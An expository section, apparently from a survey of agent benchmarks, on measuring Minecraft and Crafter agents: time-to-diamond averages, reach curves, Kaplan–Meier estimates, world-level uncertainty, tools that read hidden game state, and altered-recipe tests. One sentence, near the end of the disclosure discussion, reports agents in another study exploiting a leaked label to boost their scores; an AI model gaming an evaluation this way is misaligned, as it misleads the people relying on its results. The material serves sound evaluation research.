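Agent B has the lower average time over all ten runs when each failure counts as the full hour it used. Its average is (9 × 35 + 1 × 60) / 10 = 37.5 minutes, and Agent A's is (4 × 20 + 6 × 60) / 10 = 44 minutes. Agent A looks much faster if we average only the successes, at 20 minutes to Agent B's 35, but that average leaves out Agent A's six failures. Agent B's slower successes may include worlds in which Agent A would have found no diamond.

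The figures of 44 and 37.5 minutes measure the average time spent searching within the first hour. They are lower bounds on the average time to a diamond, because the failed runs would have needed more than 60 minutes. They also depend on the 60-minute limit, so they are hard to interpret without it.

*Optimus-1* reports that successful attempts at the diamond tasks took people 12.4 minutes on average and the agent 19.2 minutes. But people failed in 83% of attempts and the agent in 88%. If every failure counts as 30 minutes, the averages become roughly 27 and 29 minutes. The gap shrinks from almost seven minutes to about two because both usually failed.

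The median is a good alternative when more than half of the runs succeed, since it doesn't depend on how long the failures would have taken. Agent B's median is below 60 minutes, while Agent A's can only be reported as more than 60 minutes.

When death ends a run, more time would not have helped. Yi and colleagues tested parts of the Minecraft route separately, and death ended the attempt. With tools that could use only what the agent had seen, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash failed 19 of 30 attempts to make a diamond pickaxe, and 18 of those failures were timeouts. It failed 23 of 30 attempts to find a Nether fortress, but 19 of those failures were deaths. A longer time limit might have rescued many of the failed pickaxe attempts, but at most four of the failed fortress attempts.

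### Reach curves

A reach curve avoids having to choose a single average. For each time t, it gives the share of all runs that have found a diamond by then:

R(t) = (runs with a diamond by time t) / (all runs)

The curve starts at zero and never falls. Its height at the time limit is the success rate, and the time at which it crosses 50% is the median. The area above the curve, up to the limit, is the average time when each failed run is counted as taking the full limit, which would be 44 minutes for Agent A and 37.5 for Agent B.

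Two agents' curves can cross: agent A might be ahead after 25 minutes and behind after 60, so the choice of time limit would decide the winner. A published success rate is one point on this curve and must be reported with its time limit. In the DEPS paper, Wang and colleagues compare their agent's diamond rate after ten minutes with the 20% rate of Baker and colleagues' agent, which they say had 20 minutes. Baker and colleagues' own paper gives a limit of ten minutes, so their agent had no more time than DEPS.

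A curve also shows when an agent has stopped making progress. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour Minecraft test in which the model turned to farming after a monster called a creeper blew it up. While it farmed, its curve for later milestones would have been flat.

If an agent isn't told the time limit, researchers can use a single run to measure its result at any shorter limit too. Yi and colleagues didn't tell their agents the limit, so when they extended some runs to two hours, they could still use the first hour as an ordinary one-hour test. An agent told it had two hours might have spent longer preparing.

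The calculation is harder when some runs have less time than others. Suppose researchers want to know how long an agent takes to get from an iron pickaxe to a diamond. If a 60-minute run reaches the pickaxe after 50 minutes, the agent has only ten minutes left to search. If it finds no diamond, it would be unfair to count that run the same as one that failed after a longer search.

The Kaplan–Meier method counts each run only for as long as researchers can observe it. Each time a run finds a diamond, the method takes the runs that were still searching and calculates the share that didn't find one. The product of these shares is the estimated chance of still having no diamond. Suppose one of eight runs finds a diamond, three then reach the limit, and one of the remaining four finds a diamond. The estimated chance of having none is 7/8 × 3/4, or 66%, so the estimated chance of having found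 one is 34%. The raw count, two out of eight, would give 25%.

With this method, Yi and colleagues estimate that Kimi K3.1 Pro has a 73% chance of finding a diamond within 40,000 ticks (33 minutes) of getting an iron pickaxe, and that DeepSeek v4.1 Flash has a 28% chance. Both used tools that could use only what the agent had seen. The method assumes that agents with little time left after getting the pickaxe would have searched as well as the others. Yi and colleagues point out that agents that get the pickaxe late may also be slower to find a diamond, which would make the estimates too high.

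### A score for depth and speed

Yi and colleagues also combine speed with progress through all 22 of their milestones. They call the result nAUC, for normalised area under the curve:

nAUC = (1 / (300 × T)) × ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt

T is the time limit, 72,000 ticks (one hour). S(t) is the value of the most advanced milestone the agent has reached by time t, from 10 points for a log to 300 for an active End portal. An iron pickaxe is worth 130 points and a diamond 150. The integral adds up the points held at every moment, and dividing by 300 × T puts the score between 0 and 1.

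If the diamond were the only milestone, an agent's average nAUC would be 1 minus its average time divided by the time limit, with each failure counted as the full limit. Agent A would score 1 − 44/60 = 0.27, and Agent B would score 1 − 37.5/60 = 0.375.

When nAUC counts all 22 milestones, the timing of the diamond has little effect on it. Suppose two agents have identical runs except that one finds its diamond after 20 minutes and the other after 50, and neither gets any further. The faster agent holds 20 extra points for 30 minutes, which raises its nAUC by only (20 × 30) / (300 × 60) ≈ 0.033. The designers chose the weights, so Yi and colleagues also report the share of runs that reach each milestone. In their tests, nAUC and final score ranked the six models in the same order when the tools could use only information the agent had seen.

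### Luck in the world

One world may have a cave with exposed diamonds near the starting point, while another may start the player on a small island. The agent's own choices add more luck, since the direction it tunnels can determine whether it hits diamonds. In Yi and colleagues' separate test of the diamond-pickaxe stage, every attempt began at the same place in the same world. The distance DeepSeek v4.1 Flash travelled still varied widely, with the middle half of attempts between 111 and 263 blocks.

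Repeating a run in one world averages out the luck in the agent's choices but not the luck of the world. Ten successes beside an exposed diamond show that the agent can do well there, and say little about other worlds. Statisticians estimate how many independent runs a set of repeated runs is worth:

effective runs = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of runs, m is the number in each world, and ρ measures how similar results from the same world are, from 0 (no more similar than results from different worlds) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.5, 50 runs split evenly across ten worlds would be worth about 17 independent runs, and ten runs in a single world would be worth fewer than two.

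Yi and colleagues therefore treat each world, rather than each run, as one data point. Each model plays five times in each of ten worlds, and they average the five results for each world before making comparisons. To estimate uncertainty, they draw ten worlds at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. They do this 10,000 times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

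They also compare set-ups within the same worlds, so an easy world helps both. If two set-ups were equally good, each would be equally likely to do better in any given world, and the chance of the same one doing better in all ten would be 2 in 1,024, or 0.2%. Even ten worlds can therefore provide strong evidence if one set-up does better in all of them.

### What a few runs can show

An exact 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If the true rate were at the lower end, a result at least this good would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, a result at least this poor would occur 2.5% of the time. When all n runs succeed, the lower end is the rate p for which pⁿ = 0.025, which is 2.5% for one run and 29% for three.

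The table applies this to results from earlier sections and to Yi and colleagues' volunteers:

| Result | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini team kills the dragon | 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| Voyager makes a diamond tool while exploring freely | 1 of 3 | 0.8% to 91% |
| The same without its skill library | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| Voyager makes a diamond pickaxe when asked | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
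| DreamerV3 agents find a diamond during training | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| Volunteers make a diamond pickaxe from an iron one | 22 of 30 | 54% to 88% |
| Human experts find a diamond in Crafter | 12 of 100 | 6% to 20% |
| DEPS finds a diamond, if it had 169 runs | 1 of 169 | 0.015% to 3.3% |
| Dreamer 4 finds a diamond | 7 of 1,000 | 0.3% to 1.4% |

Some of the intervals are too narrow because they assume independent runs. For example, the 100 Crafter games in Hafner's study came from only five people. Dreamer 4's thousand episodes give a precise rate for one trained agent, but a second agent trained the same way might have a different rate.

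Agents A and B are harder to tell apart than they looked. Four successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate between 12% and 74%, and nine in ten are compatible with a rate between 55% and 99.7%. By Fisher's exact test, if the agents were equally good, a gap at least this wide would appear about 6% of the time.

Detecting a small improvement takes far more runs. *Optimus-1* reports that its agent succeeds in 11.6% of attempts at diamond tasks, compared with 9.0% for JARVIS-1, and describes this as a 29% improvement. There are seven diamond tasks with at least 30 runs each, and if each agent had 210 runs in total, the standard error of the difference would be about three percentage points, which is larger than the 2.6-point difference.

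Six successes in six runs are enough to put the lower end of the confidence interval above 50%, but getting it above 90% takes 36 successes in 36 runs. For an agent that succeeds about half the time, a hundred runs give a margin of about ten percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 50%, researchers need about 93 runs of each agent.

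The average time to a diamond is even less certain when successes are rare, because only successful runs can be included in it. Dreamer 4's average of 21 minutes comes from seven of its 1,000 episodes.

### Settings that change speed and success

Two studies can use the same clock and the same number of runs and still give an agent very different tasks:

| Setting | Effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
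| Difficulty | Weaker monsters mean fewer deaths and less time spent hiding or fighting | Easy for Yi and colleagues and the Gemini team; Normal for the Claude Opus 5 dragon run; Peaceful for Malde's |
| Respawning | Death costs time instead of ending the run | Yi and colleagues allow it in full runs; the MineRL competition did not |
| Keeping items | The agent doesn't have to recover or remake its tools | Voyager kept them; Baker and colleagues' agent dropped them |
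| Starting place | A poor start delays the first tree or cave | Yi and colleagues moved five of their ten starting points, inland from a shore or down from a treetop |
| Choice of seed | A known or favourable world shortens the search | Malde used a world known from speedrunning; the Gemini team had a random one |
| Starting items | The agent skips part of the chain | *Optimus-1* starts with nothing, while its paper notes that DEPS and JARVIS-1 start with tools |
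| Amount of ore | Diamonds are easier to find | *Optimus-1* raises the chance of diamonds generating from 0.0846% to 20% |

Respawning affects which measure reveals that an agent dies often. If death ends the run, the agent's success rate is low, but its average time to success may look excellent because only its quick, lucky runs survive. If it can respawn, dying mainly makes its successes slower. When tested on the iron pickaxe stage alone, with ten minutes and no respawning, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash succeeded in only half of its attempts, and nine of its 15 failures were deaths. In full one-hour runs with respawning, it got an iron pickaxe 92% of the time. The longer limit accounts for part of this difference, and the starting conditions also differed, so the effect of respawning alone is unknown.

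Dying can even save time in Minecraft, because a player who dies returns to their bed. The Gemini agents jumped into the void on purpose to leave the End quickly. An agent that has stored its valuables and has a bed near its base can likewise die instead of walking home from a mine. Its time-to-diamond might then improve even though it hasn't become better at searching.

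## Does the agent find the diamond, or do its tools?

When a language model calls a tool to mine diamond ore in Minecraft, the tool usually finds the ore by looking up its position in the game's data, even if the ore is behind solid rock and the agent has never seen it. Yi and colleagues gave three mid-sized models tools that could use only what the agent had seen, and the models got a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs. With tools that could read hidden game state, as many Minecraft tools can, the same models got one in 76% to 94% of runs.

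### How a tool finds buried ore

A Minecraft server sends each player data about every block in the surrounding area, in chunks 16 blocks wide that run from the bottom of the world to the top. On a person's computer, the game draws only the surfaces in view. PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer* keeps all the loaded chunks in memory and lets a program search them, including blocks hidden from view. Its documentation lists "Milliseconds to find any block" as a feature.

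Voyager's mineBlock function relies on this search. GPT-4 calls the function with the name of a block, such as diamond ore, and the function then takes three steps:

1. It searches the loaded chunks for that type of block within 32 blocks of the character, without checking whether rock is in the way.
2. It chooses a match and walks the character to it.
3. It mines the block and picks up what drops.

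Mineflayer also has a function that checks whether the character can see a given block, but the search doesn't use it. The model therefore doesn't have to decide where to dig, though it still has to work out that it needs an iron pickaxe and get within range of a diamond.

In one attempt at Yi and colleagues' diamond-pickaxe stage, the tools could use only what the agent had seen. The agent travelled about 466 blocks in its 15 minutes and found no diamond. In another attempt, the tools could search the loaded chunks, and the agent mined three nearby ore sites and finished in 64 seconds after travelling about 35 blocks.

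### Three ways in

Hidden game state can reach an agent at three points, which Yi and colleagues call push, query and tool:

| Entry point | How the information gets in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Push | Software puts it in the model's input without a request | Voyager's prompt names the types of block within 32 blocks |
| Query | The model, or a program it writes, asks for it | A program calls Mineflayer's block search and prints the coordinates |
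| Tool | A routine reads it while acting, or returns it afterwards | mineBlock heads for ore that the agent has never seen |

The tool entry is easy to overlook because an agent's tools can lead it straight to buried diamonds even when the prompt reveals nothing hidden. Crafter's text wrapper avoids this problem because it describes only objects in view and each action affects only the player or the adjacent square.

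Yi and colleagues call an agent evidence-closed if each of its decisions, including those inside its tools, depends on the world only through facts the agent has evidence for. This can be tested with two worlds that have looked identical to the agent so far, but where the diamond is behind the left wall in one and the right wall in the other. Given the same random choices, an evidence-closed agent must do the same thing in both. If the agent goes to the correct wall in each world, it is using leaked information that it has no evidence for.

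### The same agent under two rules

EviCraft, which Yi and colleagues published in November 2026, lets researchers change what the tools can read while keeping the agent, tools and worlds the same. It has two main settings.

Under the **seen-only** rule, software casts rays from the character's eye in every direction, up to 64 blocks, and records the first solid surface each ray hits. It also records whatever the character touches or digs up. A record expires after 20 seconds unless the agent sees the block again. Tools have to choose targets and routes from these records.

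Under the **loaded-world** rule, the records cover every block and creature within four chunks of the character in each direction, over the full height of the world. This copies the access Mineflayer gives a program.

The agent writes a short program at each turn, using 46 ready-made abilities, and it can request screenshots. It also has written guides to tasks such as mining ore. Six models each played 50 one-hour games under each rule, five in each of the ten worlds. The score is the value of the furthest milestone, out of 300. In the table, the first number in each pair is for seen-only and the second for loaded-world:

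| Model | Average score | Games reaching an iron pickaxe, of 50 | Games reaching a diamond pickaxe, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154.4 / 198.0 | 50 / 50 | 22 / 49 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 139.6 / 176.8 | 46 / 48 | 14 / 43 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 / 177.8 | 41 / 50 | 14 / 45 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 / 168.6 | 45 / 49 | 9 / 36 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122.0 / 157.8 | 35 / 48 | 4 / 28 |
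| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46.2 / 56.2 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 |

The first five models scored higher under the loaded-world rule in all ten worlds, by 32 to 44 points on average. Qwen 3.5 9B gained ten points, but the 95% interval for that gain includes zero. It almost never makes an iron pickaxe, so knowing where the diamonds are does little to help it.

The rule affected scores more than the choice among the top four models did. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest, led the three Flash models by 15 to 18 points when all four had seen-only tools. But each Flash model with loaded-world tools scored 14 to 23 points higher than Kimi with seen-only tools. A reader who compared two papers without checking their tools could easily conclude that the weaker model was better.

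Nearly all the Flash models' games reached an iron ingot under both rules, since iron is common and often exposed in caves. Under the seen-only rule, their success rate drops sharply at the diamond, and at most 4% of their games reached obsidian. Kimi got a diamond in 72% of its seen-only games but usually failed at the next search. It reached obsidian in 12% of these games and never entered the Nether. Under the loaded-world rule, it reached obsidian in 82% of games and entered the Nether in 52%.

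Lack of time explains only a little of this. With seen-only tools, the median game for each Flash model still had 44 to 49 minutes left when the agent made its iron pickaxe. When Yi and colleagues let DeepSeek's seen-only games run for two hours, its diamond rate rose from 32% to 46%, still 30 points below its one-hour rate with loaded-world tools.

The agents also knew where to look. Their written guides gave the depths at which each ore occurs and recommended branch mining, which means digging a series of tunnels through rock likely to contain ore. In a separate two-hour task, the agents dug blindly between two and 23 times as often under the seen-only rule as under the loaded-world rule, so they did try to search, but they often found nothing.

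### Which difference between the rules matters?

The two rules differ in more than line of sight. They also cover different distances, and the seen-only records expire. Yi and colleagues therefore changed one feature at a time, mostly with DeepSeek v4.1 Flash:

| Setting | Score | Games reaching a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Seen-only | 139.6 | 32% |
| Seen-only, but records expire after 4 seconds | 126.0 | 24% |
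| Seen-only, but block records never expire | 140.6 | 38% |
| Seen-only, but rays pass through rock | 174.2 | 86% |
| Loaded-world | 176.8 | 90% |
| Loaded-world, but with half the range | 178.8 | 92% |

Removing the line-of-sight test raised the score by 34.6 points, 93% of the 37.2-point gap between the two main rules. For GLM 5.3 Flash, the same change closed 96% of the gap. The score hardly changed when the agent could remember every block it had seen, or when the loaded-world tools had half the range. The advantage of loaded-world tools therefore comes almost entirely from reading blocks hidden behind rock.

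The next test gave only the tools access to the loaded world. They could read it while running and report what they found, while the prompt and the answers to the model's own queries stayed limited to what the agent had seen. This closed 70% of the gap for DeepSeek (95% interval 48% to 92%) and 98% for GLM (95% interval 81% to 121%). The diamond rate rose from 32% to 80% for DeepSeek and to 88% for GLM.

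GLM's recovery was 98% overall but uneven. The model got diamonds more often in this test than with the full loaded-world rule (88% versus 76%), but reached obsidian less often (26% versus 38%).

One tool, meant to dig a tunnel until it reaches a given type of block, can reveal the location of blocks the agent has not seen. In 737 of DeepSeek's 851 calls, it returned a target's coordinates before the character had broken a single block. When Yi and colleagues limited only this tool's lookup to blocks the agent had seen, the share of the gap closed fell from 70% to 48%, although the two intervals overlap.

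The test shows that cleaning up the prompt and the queries isn't enough when the tools can still read through rock. The percentages don't mean that tools cause 70% of the leak and prompts and queries cause the other 30%, because the researchers never let hidden information through the prompt or the queries alone. If the prompt had listed the coordinates of every buried diamond, the model could have dug towards them, and that might also have closed most of the gap.

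### Testing one stage at a time

In a full game, an agent may miss a diamond because it lost time earlier. Yi and colleagues removed this problem by dividing the route into eleven stages, each with a fixed starting point and the necessary supplies. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash attempted every stage 30 times under each rule.

Five stages involve nothing hidden, such as collecting logs, making a furnace or building a Nether portal from obsidian that the agent already has. The agent succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts with seen-only tools and 149 of 150 with loaded-world tools. In the five stages that require a search, it succeeded in 41 and 125 of 150. The table includes those stages and a sixth that mainly tests combat, along with GLM's results:

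| Stage | DeepSeek, seen-only / loaded-world, of 30 | GLM, seen-only / loaded-world, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 15 / 30 | 17 / 27 |
| Diamond pickaxe | 11 / 30 | 9 / 28 |
| Obsidian | 8 / 19 | 2 / 21 |
| Find a Nether fortress | 7 / 23 | 1 / 19 |
| Kill blazes for their powder | 2 / 7 | 2 / 3 |
| Activate the End portal | 0 / 23 | 0 / 10 |

The blaze stage starts inside the fortress, so it requires little searching. All the failed attempts ended with the agent's death. With loaded-world tools, DeepSeek met the blazes sooner, taking its first fireball damage after a median of 37 seconds instead of 67, but it still usually lost the fight.

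The thirty volunteers who attempted the diamond stage also used the seen-only tools. They succeeded 22 times, twice DeepSeek's total under the same rule, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Finding diamonds in 15 minutes is therefore possible without hidden information.

The volunteers, however, saw the agent's records as a three-dimensional drawing with coordinates, while the model received them as structured text. Their higher success rate may come partly from that drawing and not only from better decisions about where to dig.

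Yi and colleagues also asked agents to collect as many types of item as possible in two hours, in any order, so an agent that couldn't find diamonds could do something else. Loaded-world tools raised the number of items that depend on underground resources, the Nether or the End by 27% to 93%, and the number that depend on creatures or loot by 52% to 69%. Items that drop directly from surface blocks increased by only 7% to 15%, and the change for items made from surface materials ranged from a 5% fall to a 20% rise. These figures leave out Qwen 3.5 9B, which hardly ever obtained items from underground. The gain was largest where the agent needed something it couldn't see, as we would expect if the tools helped by giving access to hidden game state.

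This task also revealed a difference between models with similar milestone scores. With seen-only tools, DeepSeek and GLM had milestone scores within about three points of each other, but DeepSeek collected 119 types of item and GLM 69. GLM obtained slightly more underground items, and DeepSeek's lead came from items it made from surface materials. The milestone score doesn't reflect that difference because both agents usually get stuck at the diamond.

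### How far the results apply

Yi and colleagues ran all the main comparisons in one harness of their own design. They also ran DeepSeek v4.1 Flash in a simpler one, where the model makes one tool call at a time and has no written guides. In the simpler harness, the gap between the rules was 44 points with the original abilities and 55 with more basic tools, compared with 37 in the main harness. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one set of prompts. But nobody has tested it with agents that might search better, such as one with a skill library that grows during play, like Voyager's, or one with separate models for planning and checking.

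Under the seen-only rule, the agent still sees in every direction at once, even in the dark, and identifies every block it sees correctly. Narrowing DeepSeek's view to a 110-degree cone cut its diamond rate from 32% to 10%. An agent that had to recognise blocks from screenshots would also misidentify some. The measured gap is therefore probably smaller than it would be for an agent with an ordinary camera view.

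The rays probably did not make the search unfairly hard by missing visible blocks. In a comparison with a denser set of rays, the standard rays found all 104 ore blocks that the denser rays first detected within 32 blocks.

The stage tests use only one world and two models. DeepSeek's perfect record in the loaded-world diamond stage might be partly due to the ore near that starting point, so success rates from these stages shouldn't be generalized to Minecraft as a whole. The full games are better evidence of general performance because they cover ten worlds. The tests of individual causes use the same ten worlds but only one or two of the six models.

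### When such tools are acceptable

A researcher may not be interested in search. Wang and colleagues state that with Voyager they were interested in testing how GPT-4 learns over a long period, rather than in "solving the 3D perception or sensorimotor control problems". They chose not to compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen, because Mineflayer makes the task so different.

This is a good defence of comparisons within one harness. Voyager and AutoGPT could use the same tools, so Voyager's faster progress isn't simply due to detecting blocks through rock. Yi and colleagues' scores also support the defence. The six models rank in the same order under both rules, except that DeepSeek and Qwen 3.8 Flash, which are within two points of each other, swap places.

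Loaded-world tools can make a test more informative. None of Kimi's seen-only games reached the Nether, while about half of its loaded-world games did. A researcher studying how agents plan and fight in the Nether would mostly see them search for diamonds in the seen-only games.

But the tools also take over work that this defence doesn't cover. Recognising a diamond on the screen is perception and swinging the pickaxe at it is motor control, but choosing which cave to explore, how deep to dig and when to give up on an area is planning. Under the seen-only rule, software still handles perception and movement, yet agents find far fewer diamonds. Part of the ability they lack is therefore a kind of planning, and testing planning is the stated aim of these studies.

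If an agent with tools that read the loaded world gets a diamond in 90% of games, it is good at the recipes, at writing programs and at staying alive, but the result isn't evidence that it can explore an unfamiliar place. The dragon kill that Faldor and colleagues report is likewise evidence of coding and teamwork, but not of exploration.

### Which published systems are affected

Yi and colleagues also examined the code of five earlier systems whose tools find the targets. Besides Voyager and *Odyssey*, these are MP5, which answers its planner's questions from the current view; ADAM, which removes hidden data from its planner's input; and MineLand, a simulator that limits how far its agents can see. The range in the last column is how far the tools search:

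| System | Prompt limited to what the agent can perceive? | Queries limited? | Tools limited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | No | No | No, 32 blocks |
| *Odyssey* | No | No such queries | No, 32 blocks |
| MP5 | Yes | Yes | No, 5 blocks |
| ADAM | Yes | No such queries | No, 32 blocks |
| MineLand | Yes | Only by an instruction in the prompt | No, 48 blocks |

All five leave the tools open, including the three whose designers restricted the prompt. When Yi and colleagues limited DeepSeek's loaded-world tools to 32 blocks, 98% of the gap remained. They didn't test a range as short as MP5's, so MP5's tools may give much less help.

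The table comes from reading the code without running the systems, and MP5's developers didn't release all of theirs. Nobody has rerun Voyager or *Odyssey* with seen-only tools, so we don't know how much their published results would change. Even so, *Odyssey*'s 92.5% diamond rate within ten minutes is poor evidence that its agent can search.

Agents in which a trained network searches using the screen image, such as Baker and colleagues' agent, JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1, don't have this problem. This is another reason not to compare their diamond rates directly with those of agents that call Mineflayer.

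In *MineNPC-Task*, Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues (2026) set looser limits on hidden information. They tested a GPT-4o companion that carries out requests from human players, such as fetching a tool or collecting 20 oak logs. They criticise earlier work for giving agents privileged access, and their own rules forbid teleporting, reading the seed or the whole map, and scanning beyond the loaded chunks. Any run that breaks these rules is invalid.

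Within the loaded chunks, however, the companion may read everything. Mohan Doss and colleagues describe the loaded chunks as "a practical proxy for line of sight", but ore buried under the player's feet is in a loaded chunk too. Their limit therefore gives much the same access as the loaded-world rule. This probably matters little when the companion is collecting logs or returning to a known storage room, but much more when it is asked to find diamonds. Even with access to hidden blocks, the companion failed 71 of 216 subtasks, often because of faulty code, inventory problems or poor navigation.

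### What to disclose

Yi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report the rule for each of the three entry points. A report should state whether the prompt and the queries cover only visible blocks. For the tools, it should give the search range and state whether route planning uses terrain the agent hasn't seen. It should also describe what a tool can return, because a tunnelling tool that reports coordinates reveals the diamond's location even if the character never goes there.

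A useful entry might read: "Diamond in 45 of 50 one-hour games; prompt and queries limited to visible blocks; tools search all loaded chunks within 64 blocks." Readers would then know that the 90% success rate doesn't measure the agent's ability to search for diamonds. Reporting a second rate, with the tools restricted to blocks the agent has seen, would show how much it relied on the tools' wider search.

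Software has to enforce limits on the agent, because a model can ignore an instruction in the prompt or write code that breaks it by accident. The same applies outside Minecraft. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to design drones for a simulated mission. Some agents used their tools to identify the hidden scenario from a leaked label, which raised the drones' survival rate in those trials by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The researchers then fixed the leak.

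Developers can check for a leak without running hundreds of games. Yi and colleagues put a character in a closed stone room with an iron pickaxe and hid diamond ore at one of two locations outside. A fixed script then called the tool that collects diamonds. With loaded-world tools, the character got the diamond at both locations, while with seen-only tools it mined nothing at either. In a control test where the character saw the ore first, the seen-only tool mined it, so the earlier failure wasn't simply a fault in the tool.

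## Does a good score show general ability or knowledge of a famous game?

Language models' training data includes a great deal about Minecraft, including its recipes, players' guides and the code of earlier bots. Crafter has much the same rules. An agent that makes an iron pickaxe may have worked out the steps, recalled them from training, or both. Generating a new world for every game stops an agent from memorising a route, but it can still rely on recalled rules, such as that a stone pickaxe mines iron, because these are the same in every world.

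When researchers changed or withheld the rules, agents built on GPT-4 did much worse, so a good part of their success came from knowing the game. We know of no published test of the leading models of late 2026 in Crafter or Minecraft with altered recipes.

### What the models already know

*ADAM* (Yu and Lu, 2024) measured recall directly with 754 questions about Minecraft recipes, such as which materials make a diamond sword. OpenAI's GPT models did clearly better than the open-weight models of the time.

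Some of the knowledge that helps in Minecraft is common sense. When Ju and colleagues filtered their tasks, they treated chopping trees and smelting iron in a furnace as things someone who had never played could work out. They classed brewing a healing potion, enchanting a sword and building a Nether portal as game knowledge. By this standard, much of the route to the first diamond requires common sense plus some exact recipes, and the route to the dragon requires much more knowledge of the game.

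Knowing Minecraft doesn't automatically help in Crafter. In *From Laws to Motivation*, the SPRING harness scored 2.0% in Crafter when its prompt contained only basic background and the action names, little more than the 1.6% for random play. It scored 8.4% with information from Hafner's paper, and 12.9% with rules that a language model had extracted from records of people playing. SPRING scored 27.3% in Wu and colleagues' own test, so only the comparison within this experiment is meaningful. Different recipes may explain part of the low score. A wooden pickaxe takes three planks and two sticks in Minecraft, but one piece of wood in Crafter. Newer models were probably also trained on Hafner's paper and Crafter's source code, so they may have knowledge of Crafter itself.

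Researchers can also reduce the advantage of remembering the game by giving every agent the recipes. Yi and colleagues let their agents look up any recipe without using game time, so forgetting a recipe is unlikely to explain why an agent failed to find diamonds in their tests.

### Altered recipes in Minecraft

Yu and Lu changed Minecraft's recipes so that some items no longer required their usual ingredients and others required new ones. They compared Voyager, which relies on GPT-4's knowledge of the game, with their own agent, ADAM, which learns the recipes by experiment.

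ADAM sees letters instead of the names of its actions. It learns what an action does in three stages:

1. It starts with every item it has discovered so far, performs the action several times, and records which items it used up and gained.
2. GPT-4 guesses from these records which items the action requires.
3. The agent removes the suspected ingredients one at a time and repeats the action. If the action still works without an item, that item wasn't necessary.

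Each agent had three runs of up to 200 steps. The table gives the number of successful runs and their average number of steps:

| Agent and recipes | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, normal | 3 of 3, 8 steps | 3 of 3, 10 steps | 3 of 3, 27 steps | 2 of 3, 113 steps |
| Voyager, altered | 2 of 3, 95 steps | 2 of 3, 152 steps | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| ADAM, normal | 3 of 3, 23 steps | 3 of 3, 33 steps | 3 of 3, 53 steps | 3 of 3, 68 steps |
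| ADAM, altered | 3 of 3, 28 steps | 3 of 3, 52 steps | 3 of 3, 94 steps | 2 of 3, 109 steps |

With normal recipes, Voyager made a wooden tool in about a third of the steps that ADAM needed, which gives a rough idea of how much recall helps. With altered recipes, Voyager took almost 12 times as long to make one and never made an iron tool. A second version, which had the diamond as an explicit goal, did no better. The two versions made iron tools in all six runs with normal recipes and in none of the six with altered ones. Chance alone would produce so clear a split about 0.2% of the time.

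The test put Voyager at an avoidable disadvantage. Voyager's software reports which ingredients are missing when crafting fails, and Yu and Lu kept these messages even though they might not match the new recipes. Voyager may have received false information about the game in addition to the wrong recipes its language model had already learned. ADAM, by contrast, could choose its starting items during its experiments, which an ordinary player can't do.

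Yu and Lu also compared language models within ADAM, to separate knowledge of the recipes from the ability to infer them. They trained some of the weaker models on the recipe questions. Each model then had 35 attempts to work out what an action required:

| Model | Correct, normal recipes | Correct, altered recipes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 32 |
| Llama 2 70B | 23 | 16 |
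| Llama 2 70B, trained on recipes | 27 | 15 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on recipes | 5 | 0 |

Learning the recipes seems to have helped Llama 2 70B slightly when they were correct, but not when they had changed. GPT-4 Turbo got every answer right in both cases. Voyager and ADAM used the same version of GPT-4, so Voyager's failure doesn't show that the model couldn't infer new recipes. Voyager had no procedure for testing recipes one ingredient at a time.

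### Altered rules in Crafter

*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) altered Crafter in three ways. It changed the terrain, so that lava might be safe to walk on, and survival, so that cows might attack. It also changed the dependencies between tasks. For example, mining stone might yield diamonds, and making a table might take two of them. An automatic check confirmed that every achievement was still possible.

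The researchers tested several agents built on GPT-4. ReAct writes down its reasoning before each action. The skill-library agent saves plans that worked, much like Voyager, and the rule-writing agent also reflects on past events and records the rules it thinks it has found. For comparison, they trained DreamerV3 from the beginning in each world for a million steps. The table shows Crafter scores:

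| What changed | ReAct | Skill library | Rule writing | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0% | 8.3% | 13.0% | 14.2% |
| Terrain | 7.6% | 11.9% | 11.8% | 13.0% |
| Survival | 8.0% | 9.7% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| Dependencies | 4.6% | 1.5% | 6.9% | 12.1% |
| Terrain and survival | 7.1% | 2.8% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| Terrain and dependencies | 3.8% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 4.2% |
| Survival and dependencies | 1.3% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 15.9% |
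| All three | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 4.0% |

Changing only the terrain or survival rules made little difference to the GPT-4 agents, but changing the dependencies roughly halved the scores of ReAct and the rule-writing agent. The skill-library agent, which stored its successful plans but not its failures, saw its score fall even further.

DreamerV3 has no prior knowledge of games, so its score gives some indication of how hard each world is to learn. When survival and dependencies both changed, DreamerV3 did slightly better than in normal Crafter, while ReAct's score fell from 8.0% to 1.3%. That world wasn't harder to learn through long practice, so ReAct's score probably fell mostly because its prior knowledge no longer applied. With all three changes, DreamerV3 also did badly, so the difficulty of the world may explain part of ReAct's low score.

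Tang and colleagues then told ReAct the rules. Its score rose from 1.3% to 9.2% in the world with changed survival and dependencies, and from 8.0% to 11.6% in normal Crafter. GPT-4 could use most of the strange rules once it had them, and its main difficulty was discovering them. Even the rule-writing agent had discovered only about 28% of the true rules after five games.

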